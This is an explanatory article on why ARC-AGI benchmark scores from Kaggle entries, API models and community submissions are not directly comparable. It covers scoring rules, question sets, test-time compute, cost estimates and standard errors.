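# Why benchmark scores of fine-tuned open models, black-box API models and private-test leaderboards are not directly comparable

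## ARC-AGI and the three kinds of systems that report scores on it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure AI systems. The score is usually the share of questions a system answered correctly, and researchers, companies and journalists rank systems by it. The ranking makes sense only if the systems took the same test under the same conditions, and often they did not. One system may have used ten dollars' worth of computing and another ten thousand, or one may have trained on questions much like those in the test. Sometimes the systems answered different sets of questions under the same benchmark name. ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle benchmarks, illustrates the problem well because its reported scores come from very different kinds of systems and its organisers publish a good deal about how they run their tests.

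Nearly every system in these rankings contains a model, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly showing the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the wanted output, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to such models mostly charge by the token. They sell it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers and get answers back without the customer ever holding the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and fine-tune it, which means training it further on data of their choice.

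### A puzzle with four cells

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI in 2019, under the name Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The idea was a test that nobody could prepare for. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe it, every task follows a logic of its own, and solving one takes no language and no knowledge of the world beyond what small children have, such as counting or seeing that a shape is one object. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark and its contests. A miniature task from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has three worked examples and one open question:

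| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The slash separates the upper row of each grid from the lower. Each number stands for a colour, with 0 as the empty background. The test taker has to infer the rule from the examples. Here the one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8.

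Answers must match the solution exactly. An answer with three eights and a zero has three of the four cells right but gets no credit, and neither does a correct pattern in a grid of the wrong size. Random guessing is unlikely to work, since even a two-by-two grid has 10,000 possible answers with ten colours. The test taker may submit two answers for each test input, which helps when more than one rule fits the examples. In all three examples above, the coloured cell is in the left-hand column, so "fill the grid with the colour on the left" fits them as well as the intended rule does. The left-hand column of the test grid is empty, so the two rules give different answers, and a solver unsure which is right could submit both.

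Real tasks are much larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. They typically come with three examples, and some have more than one test input. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) counts 167 test inputs in one set of 120 tasks. People see the grids as coloured squares, but the task files store them as lists of integers, so a language model can read the puzzle as text.

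### Three versions, two ways of scoring

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder tasks. Several rules may apply at once, one step may depend on the result of the step before, or a detail such as the colour of an outline may decide which rule holds. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says a person needs about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, although *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives a lower average of 2.7 minutes for the second version. At least two ordinary people still solved each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation task within two attempts. The AI systems of early 2025 did far worse on the new version than on the old one. OpenAI's o3, on its medium setting, scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, so an ARC-AGI score for o3 means very little without the version number.

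ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, drops the worked examples altogether. It consists of small turn-based video games, which the organisers call environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a handful of keys, or can click on a cell, but gets no instructions and does not know what counts as winning. Each environment has several levels. The score no longer counts correct answers. It measures how few actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time, a quantity with the name Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each completed level the formula is

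level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

where the human figure is roughly that of the median player who finished the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* works through a level that takes a human 10 actions. A system that also needs 10 scores 100% on it, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap of 1.15 limits what an unexpected shortcut can earn. Later levels weigh more than early ones, in proportion to their number, and an unfinished game limits the total: a system that completes four levels out of five gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however well it played. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

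This means an ARC-AGI-3 percentage measures something different from an ARC-AGI-2 percentage. A system that finishes every level of every game but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. A system that finishes a quarter of the games at human efficiency and completes no levels in the rest also scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, though it does add to the cost of running the system.

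All three versions of ARC-AGI were hard for AI when they appeared, but none is very hard for the best systems now. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the leading model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on it. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that feeds a model the questions and manages its memory) and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

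### Who enters, and on which questions

ARC Prize publishes some of its questions and withholds the rest. It divides the withheld questions into a semi-private set, which it sends to outside companies' servers when it tests their models, and a fully private set, which it keeps off those servers. The set used to test a system depends mostly on what kind of system it is.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs the ARC Prize competition. A team uploads its whole system, including weights, and Kaggle runs it on a standard machine with no internet connection. The system therefore cannot call an API, so the team must have the weights of any model it uses. In practice, the leading teams fine-tune a small open-weight model on ARC-like puzzles. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, started from a model with eight billion weights, and NVIDIA's NVARC team, who won in 2025, used one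 with four billion. One exception is a team called alijs, which reached 40% on ARC-AGI-1 with brute-force program search, which tries combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduces the examples.

Every entry gets the same small compute budget. In 2024 this was one P100 graphics chip for less than 12 hours, worth about $10 according to Chollet and colleagues. For ARC-AGI-2 it is $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. For ARC-AGI-3 it is one graphics chip for nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contrasts this limit with the unlimited time given to systems tested on the public games. The final ranking uses the fully private set, and prize money goes only to teams that publish their solution.

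The best-known models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, cannot take part in such a contest because their owners do not release the weights. ARC Prize tests them itself on the semi-private set and publishes the results on its Verified Leaderboard. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation chooses which models to test, and a commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month. The theory is that a provider with that many paying customers has reason to build a generally useful model rather than one that is good at ARC puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the model gets the task and returns a grid, by default without tools such as code execution. ARC Prize runs the test only once.

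The policy caps a run at $10,000, which is 200 times the Kaggle budget for ARC-AGI-2. The cap is evidently not absolute, since the published GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each. Open-weight models can also appear on the Verified Leaderboard. If the creator offers no API, ARC Prize tests the model through another company that hosts it, so the test is much more like that of any other API model than like a Kaggle run.

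Outside builders can also get onto the leaderboard by writing a program around one or more API models, publishing the complete code, and asking ARC Prize to run it on the semi-private set. ARC Prize accepts few of these requests. It accepted Land's system, which scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $38.99 a task. That score therefore reflects several commercial model calls and a good deal of Land's own engineering. The chart also plots Kaggle entries in the same space as the bare API models, with a label for the type of system and an axis for the cost per task.

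Everyone else can report to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Builders run the test themselves, nearly always on published questions, and ARC Prize lightly reviews each submission without checking the score. In July 2026 a system called Tycho entered with 100.0% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A perfect score on this set is weak evidence of general ability, even if it was reported accurately. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. The leaderboard also includes a few older results that ARC Prize did verify on semi-private questions, such as Jeremy Berman's 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and several entries labeled as results on the public training set, whose tasks are simpler than the evaluation tasks.

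The table gives the usual question set for each kind of entry and its size in each version.

| Kind of entry | Who runs the test | Question set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition | Kaggle, offline | Fully private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 games |
| API models and selected programs built on them | ARC Prize | Semi-private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 games |
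| Community results | The builders | Public, for evaluation or demonstration | 400 tasks | 120 tasks | 25 games |

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also have public training tasks. The first version has 400. For the second, the guide gives 1,000, while *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists only the 400 carried over from ARC-AGI-1. The guide's number is probably right, because 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks add up to the 1,120 files in the official repository. The number of tasks in a set also limits how finely a score can distinguish two systems. On a set of 100 tasks with one test input each, a single task changes the score by one percentage point.

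### Four numbers from 2024

In December 2024, ARC Prize announced the results of that year's competition on ARC-AGI-1. A team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but won nothing because it chose not to publish its solution. ARC Prize also reported results for what was then called the public leaderboard, a misleading name because its main scores came from the semi-private set. A program by Jeremy Berman ranked first there with 53.6%. Entries on this leaderboard could use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, about 1,000 times what the Kaggle competition allowed.

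ARC Prize (2024) found it surprising that the two lists "tracked closely". From this, Chollet and colleagues concluded in their technical report that better algorithms matter a lot and that beating ARC-AGI may not take massive computing power. That conclusion assumes that 55.5% and 53.6% measure the same thing. But ARC Prize warned in its announcement that the private, semi-private and public sets might differ in difficulty for humans, which would make comparisons across them "tricky".

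OpenAI's o3 preview followed two weeks later. After training on part of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with roughly 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) discloses these conditions near the top, but other accounts include fewer of them. The headline of Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* gives the higher score without the budget. *ARC-AGI-2*, from ARC Prize's own researchers, names the question sets and estimates the costs, but presents the scores as one continuous climb, from 34% to 55.5% in the competition and then to 76% and 88% with o3.

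By that account, o3 had passed the 85% required for the competition's Grand Prize. ARC Prize did not award it, and said it would keep the contest going until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored as high. o3's best score was 32 percentage points above MindsAI's, but nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of that difference came from o3 being a better model.

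## What a benchmark score measures and when two scores are comparable

A benchmark score depends on at least seven things, and the model is only one of them:

score = f(model, related training, sampling rule, budget, harness, questions, grader)

Related training means anything the system learned from data resembling the test. The sampling rule sets how many answers the system draws for each question and which it submits. The budget limits computing, time or money. The grader is the procedure that turns answers into a score. Everything on the list except the model is part of the test conditions.

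Changing the test conditions can change a score more than changing the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks when ARC Prize showed it each puzzle and asked for the answer. Jeremy Berman's program used the same model and scored 53.6% on the same set. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the program had Claude write up to 500 small Python functions per task, tested them on the worked examples, and based the next round on the best ones.

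A score also depends on the choice of questions. With six samples per task, the o3 preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks and 82.8% on the public ones. The way missing results are counted can change a score too. When ARC Prize tested the released version of o3 on its medium setting, it received results for only 93 of the 100 semi-private tasks. Fifty-three correct answers would be 53% of 100 tasks but 57% of 93.

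### Four questions about a pair of scores

Two scores are comparable when a reader can credit their difference to the thing under comparison, and not to some other difference in the test conditions. Whether a given pair is comparable therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. Most people who compare scores have one of these questions in mind:

| Question | What has to match | What may differ |
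|---|---|---|
| Which model is more capable? | All the test conditions | The model |
| Which method is better? | Model, budget, questions, grader | The technique under study, such as the harness or sampling rule |
| What is achievable at all? | Nothing, since one genuine score is enough | Everything |
| Which system should a buyer choose? | Questions and grader, which should also resemble the buyer's own work | Anything the seller bundles, if the buyer knows the price and speed |

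Claude's scores of 14% and 53.6% are good evidence about the effect of method. The model and the tasks were the same, so the gain of about 40 points came from Berman's program, including the extra computing it used. The scores don't show whether another program could have done more with the same money. The 53.6% also can't be used to rank Claude against other models. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks with the plain prompt, so the fair comparison is with Claude's 14%.

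ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (September 2024) reports scores of 21.2% for o1-preview and 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 400 public tasks with the same prompt. On average, o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per task and Claude took 0.3. A buyer who needed quick answers would choose Claude, but it is harder to say which model was more capable, because nobody knows what Claude would have scored with 14 times as long to work. ARC Prize concluded that there is no objective way to report a single score once systems can use varying amounts of computing at test time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found much larger differences in efficiency, of more than a thousandfold, between systems of similar accuracy.

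The o3 preview's score of 87.5% shows that an AI system could solve most of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, and that conclusion doesn't depend on MindsAI's 55.5%. ARC Prize also reported at the time that a large ensemble of cheap Kaggle entries reached 81% on the private tasks, which shows what cheap methods could achieve together but doesn't rank the teams. A buyer would have noticed that o3's high-compute run cost about $4,560 per task by ARC Prize's later estimate, while a person would do a task for about $5. The o3 and MindsAI scores can't show whether o3 was the better model or used the better method, because the model, training, sampling, budget and questions all differed at once.

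### The usual inference, premise by premise

People who cite benchmark scores usually have an argument like this in mind, though they tend to state only the first line and the last:

1. System A scored higher than system B on benchmark X.
2. Benchmark X measures ability Y.
3. The test conditions were equal, or the differences did not matter.
4. So A has more of ability Y than B.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions, and that stronger conclusions need more of them. Even inferring a system's expected score on new questions of the same sort from its observed score requires assumptions. It is enough that the test questions are numerous, are a random sample of questions of that sort, and are independent of the model (so they were not in its training data).

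The first premise can be false even when both scores are correct. The scores may come from different sets of tasks, as MindsAI's 55.5% and Berman's 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 do, or A may have scored higher by chance.

The second premise concerns construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. As *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, formal checks for this come from testing traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. One check looks at correlations between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark whose scores correlate no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz. There would then be little reason to think that it measures mathematical ability in particular. Critics have a similar worry about ARC, which *Definitional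 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A cautious reader can avoid the problem by concluding only that A is better than B at ARC-AGI tasks, but that conclusion still needs the first and third premises.

The claim that the differences did not matter can be tested, and occasionally someone does so. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a case in which researchers followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking held because every model was tested on both sets. If half the models had reported scores on the old images and half on the new, a weaker model could easily have ranked above a stronger one. The ARC-AGI-1 lists of 2024 had the same problem because they compared scores from different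 test sets.

### Controlling for prior knowledge and training

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that even when two systems take the same test with the same budget, their scores don't show which is more intelligent if one of them has practised on thousands of similar puzzles. The paper introduced the ARC benchmark because of this problem.

Chollet's argument starts with chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and we can infer a general ability to learn. The inference fails for machines because engineers can produce skill without that ability, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet calls these priors and experience. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores good moves for a vast number of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, plays the move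 for the nearest stored one. With enough entries, the table can reach any level of skill at that game, but it is no help with any other.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In rough form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest program that works in training needs a lot of changes to work in the test. All the quantities except skill come from the lengths of computer programs. Let H be the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and H₀ the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when it can also draw on everything in the untrained system. Then

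priors = (H − H₀) ÷ H

If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down from scratch and only 200 with the system's help, the system's priors are 0.8, because it supplies 800 of the 1,000 bits. Experience is the total amount by which each new piece of data during training shortens what is left to write down.

For a fair comparison, Chollet wants two systems to share a range of tasks and start from similar priors. The tester then fixes a level of skill that both can reach and compares how much experience each needed to reach it. Leaderboards instead rank systems by the highest skill they reached, which Chollet says does not compare intelligence. He also wanted ARC tasks to be hard to generate artificially, so that nobody could get a good score just by training on large amounts of practice material. By 2024 a team from MIT and Cornell was training on 400,000 synthetic ARC tasks, and ARC Prize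 reported that this improved the team's performance. The team's system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

The main objection is that someone who needs a job done cares whether the system can do it, and has no reason to mark it down for having practised. Many definitions of intelligence are consistent with this view. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 of them into an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without mentioning how the system acquired that ability. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, likes Chollet's definition but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

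Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal, and he doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. The objection seems right about buyers, but it doesn't refute his point about comparisons. If the question is which system learns better from a few examples, a difference in how much each was trained on the task can produce the whole gap between their scores.

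In practice, nobody can calculate these quantities. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and Chollet grants that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. Outsiders can't check whether API models meet this condition because their providers disclose little about the training data.

### How far chance can move a score

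Two scores can also differ by luck. To see by how much, treat the test questions as random draws from a large pool of similar questions, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Suppose the system solves a randomly drawn question with probability p, and give it 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average result is p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it, so the variance, which is the average squared distance, is

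p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent results add up, so the total over n questions has variance np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n. Dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of this is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On a reasonably large test, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The o3 preview scored 75.7% on 100 tasks, so the standard error is √(0.757 × 0.243 ÷ 100), or 4.3 percentage points, and the margin is about 8 points either way, from roughly 67% to 84%. The true margin is probably a little smaller, because some tasks must have earned partial credit to produce a score of 75.7%, and Miller points out that the formula tends to overstate the error in such cases.

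MindsAI's 55.5% and Berman's 53.6% each have a standard error of 5.0 points. The two systems answered different questions, so their errors are independent, and the standard error of the difference is √(5.0² + 5.0²), or about 7 points. The actual difference is 1.9 points, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much nearly four times in five. Because the tests are so small, the scores are also compatible with MindsAI's system being 15 points better or 10 points worse, so their closeness is weak evidence that the systems perform similarly.

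The 32-point gap between MindsAI and o3's best run is more than five standard errors, which is too large to be chance. That doesn't make the two scores comparable, because a standard error accounts for random variation in the questions and answers, but not for differences in compute or in training on similar tasks.

Land's ARC-AGI-2 system scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a difference that chance alone could explain. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points. Land suggests three likely reasons for the lower score, all of which may be real: the system was not developed on the semi-private tasks, the API mode disabled tool calls, and the API was unstable during the official run.

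This also makes one of ARC Prize's rules look too strict. For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score when the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. If both sets were random draws from the same pool, a system that solves half the tasks and has no unfair advantage on the public set would meet that standard only slightly more than a third of the time. ARC Prize tries to match the sets in difficulty, which should improve the odds somewhat.

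The formula also assumes that the n results are independent. Land counts 167 test inputs in the 120 public tasks, but inputs from the same task share a rule, and a system that misses the rule will probably fail on all of them. Using 120 for n is therefore safer than using 167. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

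Anyone who uses a benchmark score to predict how a system will do on other tasks has to account for chance in which tasks were selected. This applies to o3's score on 100 ARC tasks, even though nobody drew them at random from a pool. That chance can be ignored when the question is only what is achievable at all, since o3 either solved those tasks or it didn't. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same exception for important open problems, where a single success is enough.

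### Comparing systems on the same tasks

When two systems answer the same questions, there is a much sharper way to compare them. Suppose A solves 60 of 100 tasks and B solves 50. The standard error of the 10-point difference depends on how far their successes overlap:

| Overlap | Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 7.0 points |
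| Large | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 3.6 points |

Only the tasks that one system solved and the other missed help to separate them. In the top row these split 30 to 20, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. In the bottom row they split 12 to 2, which a coin would do about once in 77 tries. The totals are 60 and 50 in both rows, so a reader who sees only the totals can't tell which case applies. The general formula for such a paired comparison is

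SE(A − B) = √((Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)) ÷ n)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the two systems succeed on the same tasks. It is usually positive, since a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference was about equal to that of a single score. If that holds for ARC-AGI-2, two systems scoring near 50% on the same 120 tasks must differ by about 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If each system had been tested on a different set of 120 tasks, they would have to differ by nearly 13 points.

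Averaging scores over several runs helps further. A model may answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another, and averaging removes much of this variation without changing the expected score. It can't remove the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 8 points to be told apart in a paired comparison, or by 2 to 4 points with averaging as well.

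ARC Prize runs each test only once. Cost is an obvious reason, since the o3 preview's high-compute run on 100 tasks cost about $456,000. The standard error formula is still valid for a single run because it covers both kinds of luck together, but the margin stays as wide as in the examples above. Reporting the best of several runs adds an upward bias that the formula doesn't cover.

Outsiders can make some of the paired comparisons by counting the tasks that one model solved and another missed, because ARC Prize publishes individual task scores from its public testing on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Its policy mentions no such breakdown for the semi-private tasks, which produce the headline scores, so readers have only the totals and Wang's rule of thumb for those.

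On many leaderboards, a difference of one rank is weak evidence that one model is better than another. *TraceDance* (2026) tested nine models on 107 small benchmarks and recalculated the ranking on 5,000 random resamples of those benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples, but the next four models, which scored between 27.2% and 29.3%, kept changing places. A reader who compares many pairs of models will also find some gaps that look significant by chance, and has to correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after this correction.

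Larger tests would make small differences in score easier to detect. Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five, even under favourable assumptions. He recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, which is eight to ten times as many as the semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 contain.

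## How computing power at test time changes a score

The same model can score very differently on the same questions depending on how much computing it uses to answer them. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing used in training. A model can use more of it in two main ways. It can reason for longer, writing out steps, checking a guess against the worked examples and starting again if the guess fails. Or it can answer the question many times, and the system then picks which answers to submit. Each complete answer is called a sample.

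Accuracy often rises by about the same amount for every tenfold increase in computing at test time. ARC Prize pointed to two examples in September 2024. OpenAI had published a curve showing this pattern for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had found it on ARC-AGI-1. His system had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task and checked them against the task's worked examples. It scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, where GPT-4o scored 5% with a plain prompt.

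A simple model could explain this pattern. A system that solves a task in one sample out of ten will probably need about ten samples to find the answer. Suppose a benchmark has 15 tasks with success rates between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10, another 15 between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and another 15 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. With ten samples per task, the system will solve most of the first group. With 100 it will also solve most of the second, and with 1,000 most of the third. Each tenfold increase in samples adds about 15 solved tasks. The gains end when the system can't solve the remaining tasks or can't identify which of its answers are right.

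A model's scores therefore form a curve, and a published score is one point on it. OpenAI chose how much computing o1 used and didn't tell customers the amount. Many later models have effort settings such as low, medium and high, and ARC Prize often tests several. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins each model's points with a line. However, these settings don't specify an amount of computing, and on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra cost less at maximum effort than at medium with either harness.

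### The o3 preview test

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested the o3 preview at two points on its curve, which OpenAI had chosen:

| Questions | Samples per task | Tokens | Score | Minutes per task | ARC Prize's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private tasks | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | 1.3 | High efficiency |
| 100 semi-private tasks | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | 13.8 | Low efficiency |
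| 400 public tasks | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% | Not given | High efficiency |
| 400 public tasks | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% | Not given | Low efficiency |

The run that used less computing power is labeled "high efficiency" because it got more correct answers per dollar. ARC Prize elsewhere calls it the low-compute run. The 1,024-sample run has also been called "o3 (High)", which is confusing because OpenAI later released a different o3 with a high effort setting.

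Using 172 times as much computing raised the score on the semi-private tasks by 11.8 percentage points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. On the public tasks the gain was 8.7 points. Both gains are probably too large to be chance, since by Wang's rule of thumb their standard errors are about 4 and 2 points. It is less clear how much extra computing produced the public gain. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 should multiply the tokens by about 171, as it did on the semi-private tasks, but the count for the public tasks rose only 86-fold. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. The samples may have been shorter or fewer, or the token count may be incomplete.

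The extra samples account for only part of o3's lead over other systems. With six samples, o3 scored 75.7%, still 20 points ahead of MindsAI's 55.5%. ARC Prize argued that o3 was a real advance and that no amount of extra computing would get GPT-4 to the same result. Greenblatt's system gives this some support, because it reached only 43% with thousands of GPT-4o programs per task, under the same $10,000 limit as o3's six-sample run. However, o3's training on public ARC tasks makes the comparison less clear.

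Even with only six samples per task, the o3 run cost $2,680 by ARC Prize's current estimate, while MindsAI had about $10 of computing in the Kaggle competition. A single o3 sample per task would still have cost about $450. The two systems' curves never overlap in cost, so they don't show which system was better at the same cost.

### One run at three prices

OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so it had no price. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of a similar product, and has since changed its choice of product twice. The table shows how this changes the cost of the semi-private runs. The $80 is ARC Prize's own figure, and the other two prices are its published costs divided by the number of tokens.

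| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples, all 100 tasks | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $2,010 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025, using o1-pro's price | $600 | $20,100 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025, using o3-pro's price | $80 | $2,680 | $27 | $4,560 |

The tokens and scores are the same in every row, but whether the six-sample run met the $10,000 limit depends on the price. At $60 or $80, the run cost well under the limit. At $600, it cost twice the limit, so the 75.7% that ARC Prize had announced as first place on its public leaderboard would not have qualified. The $600 price was a reasonable guess at the time. According to Dataconomy (2025), Mike Knoop thought o1-pro was the closer match because o3 had used so much test-time compute.

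ARC Prize's published table still mixes two of these prices. Three of its four rows use $80 per million tokens. The fourth, for six samples on the public tasks, gives a cost of $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. At $80 per million, the total would be about $8,900. In the table, the same model with the same number of samples seems to cost $26 per task on one set and $167 on the other.

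Other people's comparisons also use outdated prices. *ARC-AGI-2*, from May 2025, gives $200 per task for the smaller run and $20,000 for the larger. The first figure matches the o1-pro price, but the second doesn't match any of the three. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), compared Gemini 3 Pro's 75% at $0.49 per task with o3's 75% at $200, which makes Gemini about 400 times cheaper. With the estimate that ARC Prize adopted a few weeks later, it was about 55 times cheaper.

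ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the larger run and said only that it had used 172 times as much computing as the smaller one. The programmer Simon Willison multiplied the $6,677 then listed for the smaller public run by 172 and got $1,148,444. ARC Prize has since published a token count, which shows that the larger public run used only 86 times as many tokens. At the same price per token, it would have cost about $570,000, or about half Willison's estimate.

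### Dollars, tokens, minutes and operations

Comparing two systems at equal computing power requires a unit for measuring it. ARC Prize uses the retail price in dollars, which is what a buyer wants to know. But that price includes the provider's profit or loss, and it can change suddenly even when the amount of computing stays the same.

Counting tokens avoids this problem and works well for comparing two runs of one model, but not for comparing different models. As a rule of thumb, producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight in use. A token from a model that uses 400 billion weights therefore takes 50 times as much arithmetic as one from the 8-billion-weight model that the ARChitects used in 2024. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same grid can take a different number of tokens in each model.

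Running time is a poor measure of how much computing a model used. The larger o3 run used 170 times as many tokens per task as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because many samples ran at once. Two measures of time for the same test can also differ widely. In ARC Prize's September 2024 post, o1-preview's average time per task was 14 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same post lists total times of 70 hours for o1 and 30 minutes for Claude on the 400 public tasks, a ratio of 140. Total time depends on how many requests the tester sends at once and how long the provider's servers make them wait, which may explain the difference.

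The number of arithmetic operations is the measure closest to the physical work done, and it doesn't depend on prices. Outsiders generally can't calculate it for an API model, because the provider doesn't disclose how many weights the model uses. ARC Prize gives no count for o3. The measure also excludes the time chips spend fetching weights from memory, which often limits their speed.

The choice of unit matters just as much in comparisons with people. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-3 testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

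All these measures normally leave out the cost of training the model and developing the system. ARC Prize does not limit spending on training before the test, so a company could spend a billion dollars making a model that answers cheaply. An API price covers some of that spending only if the provider recovers it from customers. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) gives a rare total that includes training. The model starts from random weights, trains on the worked examples during the test, and finishes in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents can be compared with another system's cost only if that cost also includes all training. Even this total leaves out the experiments and earlier versions that led to the final design.

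### Two kinds of budget cap

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives the original reason for limiting computing in the competition. Without a limit, someone with a data centre could solve ARC-AGI-1 by trying combinations of grid operations until one worked. The competition limits hardware and running time. The leaderboard for API models, which began in 2024, limits spending instead.

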